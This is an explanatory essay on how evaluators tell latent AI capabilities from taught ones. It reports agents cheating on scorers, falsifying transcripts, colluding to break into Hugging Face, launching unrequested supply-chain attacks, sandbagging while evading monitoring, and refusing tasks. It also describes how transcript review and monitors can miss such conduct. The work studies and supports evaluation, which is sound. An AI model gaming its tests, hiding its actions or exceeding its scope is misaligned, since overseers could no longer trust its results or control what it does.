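One sign that a model already had an ability is that few of its parameters have to change to bring the ability out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Models have billions of parameters, so changing so few probably redirects the model towards something it had already learned rather than storing a whole new skill.

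Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure in bits how much useful information a model takes from its training data. They use the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a higher probability gives a lower loss.

As the model trains on *n* examples, researchers record its loss on each one just before it learns from it. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, *L*, and add up the differences:

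EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example *i* before training on it − *L*)

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit. After 100 training examples, both have a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions, which corresponds to a probability of about 93% for the correct answer.

Model A's loss drops to 0.1 bits after the first example and stays there, so only that example contributes to its EDL, which is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9 bits. Model B improves evenly, so its loss averages 0.55 bits over the 100 examples and its EDL is 100 × (0.55 − 0.1), or 45 bits. The training seems to have elicited an ability that A already had and taught B a new one.

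One example can be enough for A because it may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. A user who asks "What is 2 + 2?" could want "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already give all three answers only needs to find out which one the user wants.

Teaching should also differ from elicitation in how much each new example helps as the training set grows. Donoway and colleagues expect each further example to add less than the one before when training elicits an ability. When training teaches a task that requires many separate facts, each new example may help more than the last until most of the facts have appeared. If the task requires 100 facts and each example contains one of them at random, it takes about 519 examples on average for every fact to appear.

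They report some support for this in a companion paper, from experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, the information it needed to learn a related task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, so learning that task now looked like elicitation rather than teaching.

A small number of bits does not prove that the ability was already there, though. Telling somebody the right combination for the lock with 1,000 combinations takes only about 10 bits (log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97), but it raises their chance of opening the lock on the first try from 0.1% to 100%. Similarly, if a model has everything a hazardous task requires except one short fact, very little training would supply that fact. We could say that the training taught the fact and elicited everything else, but the important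 point for assessing the danger is how little was missing.

The measure also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models are fair only if the method is the same. Researchers using it can mistake learning an answer format for learning the task, unless they score only the answer itself. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning.

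Researchers can also check whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. Suppose a model that failed at translating French is fine-tuned only on words for animals and can then translate words for furniture. It can't have learned the furniture words from the fine-tuning, so it must have learned them earlier.

Greenblatt and colleagues found this kind of transfer in their locked models. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics recovered performance in the others as well as training on all of them. Training on mathematics also helped unlock coding, and vice versa. Considerable transfer occurred even when each area had its own password. The effect was less consistent across MMLU subjects.

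Transfer is good evidence that a model already knew vocabulary, because learning the word for a cat doesn't help it work out the word for a chair. It is weaker evidence that a model already had a general skill, because a model that learns to check its working on algebra problems may then do better at geometry, even if it never checked its working before. Anyone claiming that an ability was latent therefore needs to explain why the training could not have taught it in a general form.

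### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them better at using existing ones. They compared models before and after training, using pass@k with large values of *k* to look for abilities that a model rarely shows.

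In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did far better than the base model when each had one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems when each had 256 attempts, and its lead grew as training continued. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in other models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and questions about images.

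The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting models. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those. The base model gave fairly high probabilities to answers that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made rare successes frequent and added no new ways of reasoning.

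Given enough attempts, even the program UNIFORM would solve every problem, so results at large *k* need careful interpretation. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within practical limits. To check whether the base model was guessing, they also examined 25 very hard problems it had solved from a set of school-level mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The figure for the trained model was 23 out of 25.

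A test limited to 256 attempts still can't reliably distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, about 97% of such tests will show no successes. If training then raised the success rate to 30%, it would seem to have created the ability.

Standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to do that, however, because it can reinforce only what the model produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, in reply to the study, that the problems at the edge of the model's ability are the ones with no correct attempts, which provide no successful reasoning to learn from. Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem during training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is 0.08%.

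According to the reply, a curriculum, which puts training problems in a deliberate order, usually from easier to harder, can take a model beyond what its base version can do. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on a hard one to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one correct attempt in eight would rise to 7.7%, and further training on that problem could then raise the success rate more. By the paper's standard, the boundary would have moved if the trained model could solve problems that the base model had failed with the same large number of attempts. This is a reasonable test, although more attempts might show that the base model could solve them after all.

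Yue and colleagues suggest that the models they tested stayed close to what pre-training had made likely during reinforcement learning, because almost any departure from it produced nonsense and earned no reward. They leave open whether much more training would change this, and they think agents that act repeatedly in an environment and learn from the results might discover something new. Such agents matter most for attacks on networks, so it would be rash to assume that their training can't create hazardous abilities.

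They also found that a model can gain abilities through distillation, in which developers train it on the written reasoning of a stronger model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model by a clear margin at every number of attempts they tried. The base model's performance is therefore a poor guide to what it could do if someone trained it on a stronger model's reasoning.

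The dispute is more about the word "capable" than about danger. If defenders detect half of an agent's failed attempts to break into a network, and detection ends the attack, then reinforcement learning that raises the agent's success rate per attempt from 1% to 30% would raise its chance of eventually getting in from 2% to 46%. A researcher may say that the agent could already do it and the training only made it more consistent, but the network would still be at much greater risk.

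### Who is able to train the model?

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it and use an ability that appears only after that training, but a customer who can only send prompts can't. Whether the model has a hazardous capability may therefore depend on who is using it. This is why the definition from Greenblatt and colleagues suits a model that a developer keeps on its own servers better than one that it publishes. If someone stole the weights from those servers, they could fine-tune the model too.

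For open-weight models, the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching it becomes a question of how many resources someone needs. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and computing. If the model lacks the ability, teaching it takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. For a hazardous task, they may also struggle to get good demonstrations or a reliable way to grade answers.

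Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with web browsing, and for cyber security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges. The further-trained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not substantially so. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

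This is much stronger evidence than a test of the model without further training would have been, because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But it covers only the training methods and data that OpenAI had in 2025, and somebody could later distil a much stronger model into gpt-oss.

Developers can also try to ensure there is little to elicit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the pre-training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than models given existing safeguards after pre-training. The filtering did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

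Three hundred million tokens is far more than the single demonstration that unlocked many of the password-locked models, as one would expect if training had to teach the knowledge instead of uncovering it. But it is a small fraction of pre-training, so a model that needed that much might still qualify as capable under the Codex definition if only the amount of training data is considered.

Filtering does not help much if someone supplies the information another way. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. On the definition from Greenblatt and colleagues, the model does not possess the capability in this case, because the prompt supplies the missing knowledge, as the French dictionary does. But an agent with internet access might find that knowledge itself.

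## Which successes and failures do not show what the agent can do?

An agent with internet access may find the published solution to the test it is taking. The scorer then records a success, although the agent only copied the answer. If an agent refuses a task, the scorer records a failure even if the agent could have finished it. Evaluators look for such cases in the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the output it got back. They can then drop the run, rescore it, or fix the cause and repeat it.

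| What happened in the run | Recorded as | How evaluators can detect it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had memorised the answer | Success | Change details of the task and see whether the agent still succeeds | Replace the task and repeat |
| The agent looked up the answer or exploited the scorer | Success | Read transcripts, by hand or with a monitoring model | Rescore as a failure, or close the loophole and repeat |
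| The task was easier than intended | Success | Compare the agent's route with the planned one | Keep the score but narrow the claim |
| The task was impossible | Failure | Have an expert try to solve it | Drop the run, or repair the task and repeat |
| The agent refused | Failure | Search for typical refusals | Repeat with a version that does not refuse |
| A tool or computer broke | Failure | Check the error logs | Repeat, or drop the run if the fault had nothing to do with the agent |
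| The scaffold did not suit the model | Failure | Count tool calls and unused tokens | Fix the scaffold and repeat |
| The agent underperformed on purpose | Failure | Look for odd failures on easy tasks, or train the model further | Treat the score as a lower limit |

Dropping runs can itself bias the results. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs on Zero Energy leave out a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Counting that run as a failure would have unfairly lowered the model's success rate to 92%. But if faults occur at random times, longer runs are more likely to be cut short, and they may also be more likely to fail. One dropped run hardly matters, but an evaluator who drops a fifth of the runs should check whether the runs that remain were the easy ones.

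In other cases, the run is valid but the claim drawn from it has to change. The router mistake on Zero Energy put both Astra models in what AISI, quoted by Mathur, calls "a position of assumed compromise". The attacks from that position were genuine, so AISI kept the scores. It plans to test future versions from starting points both outside and inside the network.

### Right answers by the wrong route

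Memorised answers are hard to detect after the run, so evaluators usually keep tasks private to prevent solutions from getting into a model's training data. They can also look for answers that the model gave without doing any work. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes such a check on 6,390 runs of private capture-the-flag tasks. A transcript with only one message from the model would have meant that the model had guessed the flag or that the scorer was broken, but AISI found no such transcripts.

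Reading the transcript catches only the most obvious cases of memorization, because an agent that remembers a whole solution and types out the commands leaves a transcript that looks like skilled work. Changing the flag stops an agent from submitting one it has memorized, but an agent that remembers the method can still use it to find the new flag.

Looking up answers and exploiting the scorer leave more evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses "cheating" for any shortcut or workaround outside a task's scope or against its rules, with or without intent to deceive. AISI had a language model review transcripts of its cyber evaluations. Common forms of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

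The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Sol and GPT-5.5 differ by about six runs, which could easily be chance. AISI found no clear link between ability and how often a model cheated, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

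These are attempts to cheat, and a failed attempt does not inflate a score. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in them. It could not rely on the models to report what they had done. When asked about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took that action.

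Undetected cheating distorts results most when genuine successes are rare. Suppose an agent properly solves a hard task in 1% of runs and gets the flag through a loophole in another 5%. If reviewers catch four out of five of those shortcuts, the ones they miss will still be 1% of runs and half of the apparent successes. One complete attack is enough to show that an agent can carry it out, but only if somebody has checked that it was genuine.

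### What is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this time it also published the results under the other two ways of scoring it.

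| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it comes closest to answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task does the agent complete by permitted means, under these instructions? |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long a task does it complete when it does not cheat? |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long a task can it get the scorer to accept, by any route? |

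The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate accounts for sampling variation but not the choice of rule, which is why the 71-hour estimate falls outside it.

A simpler example shows what each rule assumes. Suppose an agent solves a task properly in 30 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (30/60) if evaluators discard the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. What we would often like to know is how frequently it would succeed if it had no way to cheat. Let *s* be the share of runs that it solved properly, *c* the share in which it cheated, and *x* the proportion of those cheating runs that it would otherwise have solved properly. Then:

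success rate without cheating = *s* + *c* × *x*

Counting cheating as failure sets *x* to 0, and counting it as success sets *x* to 1. Discarding the cheating runs sets *x* to *s*/(1 − *c*), the success rate in the remaining runs, which is 50% here. The true value of *x* cannot be calculated from the 100 runs. If the agent cheats only when it is stuck, *x* is close to 0 and METR's usual rule is nearly right. If it uses a loophole whenever it finds one, *x* may be much higher.

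If the evaluators caught every case of cheating, the observed rate without cheating must lie between 30% and 70%. If 5 of the 30 solutions counted as proper involved undetected cheating, the lower end falls to 25%.

In METR's test, discarding runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the curve had to extend well beyond the remaining tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

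METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also notes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure might change with different instructions.

The rule for scoring cheating also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol's horizon would have been more than ten times as long if cheating counted as success.

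A company deciding whether to give an agent a week's programming should look at the lowest figure, because a solution that only fools the tests is useless to it. For hazardous tasks, the highest figure is relevant only to the extent that skill at finding loopholes in METR's test environment carries over to real systems. An attacker has no reason to respect the rules, but a real target has no hidden answer file to exploit.

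METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far beyond the best existing models. This judgment is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump. Closing the loopholes and repeating the runs would be more informative, because METR could then measure *x* instead of assuming it.

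### When the wrong route is dangerous in itself

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had mistakenly been given tasks with no possible solution.

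Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. The agents already had a way to produce correct flags, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's own account was different, and *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises it as a break-in to get test solutions and cheat.

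The motive is relevant to what similar agents might do next time, but the evidence for it has limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The conclusion that the break-in happened doesn't depend on that analysis.

On ExploitGym itself, a pass obtained by tampering with the scorer would have been a false success, and a failure on an impossible task would have been uninformative. But the same runs are strong evidence about a different hazardous ability, breaking into a real company's live systems. An evaluator who only rescored them all as failures would have missed the most important result.

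The incident does not provide a success rate for that ability, because it was one joint operation and not a series of separate attempts. It also does not show what a single agent could do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Any claim about capability based on the incident should be about several hundred agents that can communicate.

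Some agents also interfered with the evidence evaluators use to catch false successes. In roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, the agent made it appear that it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases were minor, but they show that reading transcripts is less reliable when an agent can alter them.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Since the unrequested Hugging Face attack, AISI has measured how often models do something similar in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, separate programs that normally block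 such activity.

It would be wrong to conclude that Astra is between four and five times as good at these attacks as Sol. The rate combines two things:

P(completes an unrequested attack) = P(starts one) × P(completes it | starts one)

Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs. It could have started an attack in every run and completed 29.2% of them, or started one in only 29.2% of runs and completed them all, so it completed at least 29.2% of the attacks it started. Its success rate when someone asks for the attack could be different, perhaps because it starts unrequested attacks only where they look easy.

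GPT-5.5's result of zero provides almost no information about its skill. The model finished in 3 of 10 runs when AISI told it to attack "The Last Ones". Reading the zero as inability would be the same mistake as counting refusals as failures.

Rates of unrequested behaviour also depend heavily on the situation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding, from a different test, that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, which reverses AISI's ranking. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope explicitly.

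### Failures that better conditions would remove

AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts is the most detailed public account of false failures in cyber tests. It covered nine models from two developers, which AISI did not name, on 71 tasks with ten attempts each. The best models solved 55% of the tasks at least once. AISI first read a sample of failed runs by hand, then used automated searches to look for the problems it had found in a subset of the transcripts.

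One model refused in at least 30% of its runs. It kept submitting variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" through the tool meant for flags, and used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 runs. AISI called this a serious fault in its results because it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks the model had not attempted. A second model refused in 10% of its runs, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning that the task might break the developer's usage policy.

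The formula for cheating also applies to refusals. An agent might succeed in 20% of runs and refuse in 30%. If it had attempted every run, its success rate would have been 20% + 30% × *x*, where *x* is now the proportion of refused runs that it would have solved. This rate is between 20% and 50%. An evaluator who reports only the 20% assumes that the agent would have failed every run it refused.

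Other agents started working and then gave up. On ten unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages from three models stated that the task could not be solved with the information provided, asked the user for more, or gave the user instructions. When a message contained no tool call, the scaffold told the model to continue, which used up tokens and filled the transcript. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* also reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high.

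AISI calls a failure "spurious" if slightly more elicitation would make it disappear. Many of these failures may have been spurious, but AISI had not yet tested which ones a different prompt or scaffold would fix. People may also disagree about what counts as "slightly more". Few people would object to repairing a broken tool, but a scaffold that reminds the agent of every step it has missed may be doing part of the task.

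The models in the study came out between February 2024 and May 2025, and the newest from each developer showed hardly any of these problems when AISI scanned a set of ten tasks. Newer agents can have different faults, so the method is likely to stay useful longer than the particular findings. In later guidance, AISI advises evaluators to check a sample of any automated scanner's labels against human judgement. It suggests more elicitation if there are many refusals, and changes to the environment if tools are faulty. The US standards agency NIST has contributed to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to carry out such reviews.

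An agent can also fail because of a general tendency, without refusing or breaking anything. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious agent takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, even if both can do the arithmetic. In the paper's model, more ability never hurts, but a tendency such as caution has to fall within a suitable range. To separate the two, the paper used questions so easy that a lack of ability was unlikely to explain a failure. Evaluators of hazardous tasks can similarly check whether an agent also gives up on tasks well within its ability.

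### Models trained without refusals

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they may also run separate classifiers that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Switching off the classifiers does not remove the trained refusals, because that training changed the model's weights. Some developers therefore give evaluators a version that never had the refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model. METR had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR does not define "railfree", but it presumably means without some of the usual safeguards.

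Evaluators can use a version of the model that does not refuse to estimate *x*, the share of refused runs in which the public model would have succeeded. Suppose the public model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, refuses in 60 and fails in 10. If the version without refusals succeeds in 65 of 100, then 30 + 60*x* = 65 and *x* is about 58%, so the public model would probably have succeeded in more than half of the runs it refused.

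This assumes that the public model and the helpful-only version are equally skilled, which may not be quite true because their weights differ. Refusal training could have made the public model slightly worse at related tasks, or the helpful-only version could have missed some training that improved the public one. A model without refusals can also give up early, misuse its tools or underperform on purpose.

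### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to deal with than a refusal because the agent appears to be trying. A developer might want a model to score badly on hazardous tasks so that the model can be released with fewer safeguards. A model might also sandbag without being told to, for example if its training had led it to pursue goals that a high score would put at risk.

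In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. Like the experiments with password-locked models, this showed that models could underperform when researchers made them do so. It did not show how often they would underperform otherwise.

In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team prepares a set of models, some of which hide an ability, and another team tries to identify those models. Because the first team knows which models hide an ability, researchers can count how many of them a method misses and how many other models it wrongly flags.

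Recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect deliberate underperformance. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, an agent would find it harder to hide deliberate failure on a long network attack than on a short question.

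These results show that Astra can sandbag when told to, and OpenAI says its findings rest largely on tests of that kind. They do not show that any of Astra's published scores are too low, but they make a transcript with no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence that a failure was genuine.

A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

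A model that recognises it is being tested will not necessarily score lower. It may try just as hard, or attack more freely because it has concluded that nothing is real. Recognition is a greater problem when evaluators measure behaviour they did not request. Help Net Security reports that AISI considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain results, since Astra might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic and see whether the rate of such behaviour changes, although a model may still recognise the more realistic version as a test.

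METR and OpenAI both detected Sol's cheating and concealment fairly easily, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also have noticed more worrying tendencies. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The argument works only if the improvement has no better explanation, such as training that really removed the behaviour. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

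### When low effort looks like inability

Suppose one agent tries in every run and succeeds in 30% of them. A second tries in half of its runs and succeeds in 60% of those, and a third tries in only 30% of its runs but succeeds whenever it tries. All three have a success rate of 30%. Running each agent 10,000 times would estimate that rate very precisely, but it would not reveal how the agents differ if runs without real effort look the same as failures despite real effort.

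Other evidence can sometimes show whether an agent failed because it lacked the skill or because it didn't fully try. An agent that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind probably isn't failing for lack of skill. One that stops with most of its token budget unused may not have made a full attempt. Neither sign would appear if an agent consistently imitated a weaker one, failing every task above a certain difficulty and using a plausible number of tokens on each failure.

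Further training is a stronger check. If the agent then succeeds, evaluators still can't tell from the score whether it was sandbagging before, was making too little effort for some other reason, or learned something new from the training. If it still fails, it is more likely that the agent can't do the task, but it may have kept underperforming during the training.

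## Which definitions do AI developers and laws use?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even if evaluators leave open whether a failed run shows that it can't do the task. Large developers have published frameworks for making this decision, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws about how they make it. Most of these documents treat capability as the best performance an attacker could get out of a model. They describe what the model could do or help someone do, but not how often it would have to succeed to count as capable.

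### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds in each field, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing kind of risk and needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way and needs safeguards during development as well.

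In cyber security, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

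These definitions depend on the target and the amount of human help. Ten successes in ten runs of "The Last Ones" alone would not have put Claude Mythos Preview at OpenAI's High level, because that network is weakly defended. A single success against a well-defended network might count for more. OpenAI does not specify how many systems are "many", or whether an agent that breaks into a hardened system once in 100 attempts "can" do so.

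The framework is much more specific about elicitation. OpenAI aims to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could extract. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds. If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model. Even then, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's real performance.

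Some thresholds concern the people or organisations that use the model. In biology, High means that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents the standard from drifting. If developers compared each new model with last year's models, each increase in danger might look small even if the total was large.

One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level in AI research is that, for several months, progress takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because people can establish it only by watching the company's research speed up, not by running an agent ten times.

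*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, but a model that passes is not automatically rated High or Critical. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and any other evidence, then makes an overall judgement.

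### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU code

In February, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework. The policy now includes recommendations for the whole industry, in a table of capability thresholds and the stronger protections recommended for each. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are based on how much a model could help particular kinds of people. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers helping better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing, cause catastrophes far worse than past ones.

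Anthropic's threshold for AI research originally referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. A doubling is hard to interpret because it has to be measured against what would have happened without the AI. Readers found the wording unclear, and Anthropic added a clearer definition in version 3.1, in April 2026.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes steps to reduce that risk. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches a critical level.

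The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. It treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, so a developer following the code has to assess more than whether a model is capable of an attack.

| Framework | What counts as a dangerous capability | Elicitation required | Who judges |
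|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Being able to do something, or help someone do it, that meaningfully raises the risk of severe harm | What the attacker in the threat model could achieve, with refusals removed and the best scaffolds | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight from a board committee |
| Anthropic | Being able to significantly help certain kinds of people cause catastrophic harm, or to speed up AI research | In the 2025 version, what a realistic attacker could achieve, including by fine-tuning | Anthropic |
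| Google DeepMind | Reaching a level that may bring a heightened risk of severe harm without added protection | Scaffolding and other additions that people are likely to use | The company's own governance bodies |
| EU code of practice | Abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, considered alongside propensities and affordances | At least the state of the art, matched to what people misusing the model could realistically do | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |

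None of the four sets a general success rate at which a model counts as capable. This is partly sensible, since the rate that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. But it means that two developers could follow their frameworks honestly and still disagree about whether a model that succeeds in three of ten runs is capable.

### "Hazardous capability" in California's SB 1047

The legal definition closest to this subject appeared in early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Under that definition, a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could be used to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The harms included mass casualties from weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting autonomously.

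A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. Under this clause, a model that refused every request for help with an attack could still have a hazardous capability, and so could a password-locked model if experts could unlock it. Like the definition in the Codex paper, the clause covered latent abilities but didn't clearly separate them from ones the experts had taught, because it didn't limit how much training they could do.

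The early bill also put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability. The determination had to include a margin for safety and account for possible later modifications to the model. Inconclusive tests would therefore not have been enough to exempt the developer.

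Legislators dropped the term before passing the bill and based the final version on "critical harms" that a model causes or materially enables. Under that version, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model subject to its own requirements. This threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger, because training on a single good demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

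### Laws that leave capability to the developer

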